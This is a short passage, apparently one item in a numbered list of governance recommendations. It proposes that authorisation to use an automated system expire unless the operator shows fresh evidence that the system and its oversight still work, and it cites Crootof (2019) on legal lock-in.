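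9. **Set an expiry date.** Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that rules become harder to change once someone has translated them into software. Permission to use the system should lapse after a fixed period unless the operator produces new evidence that both the system and its oversight still work.
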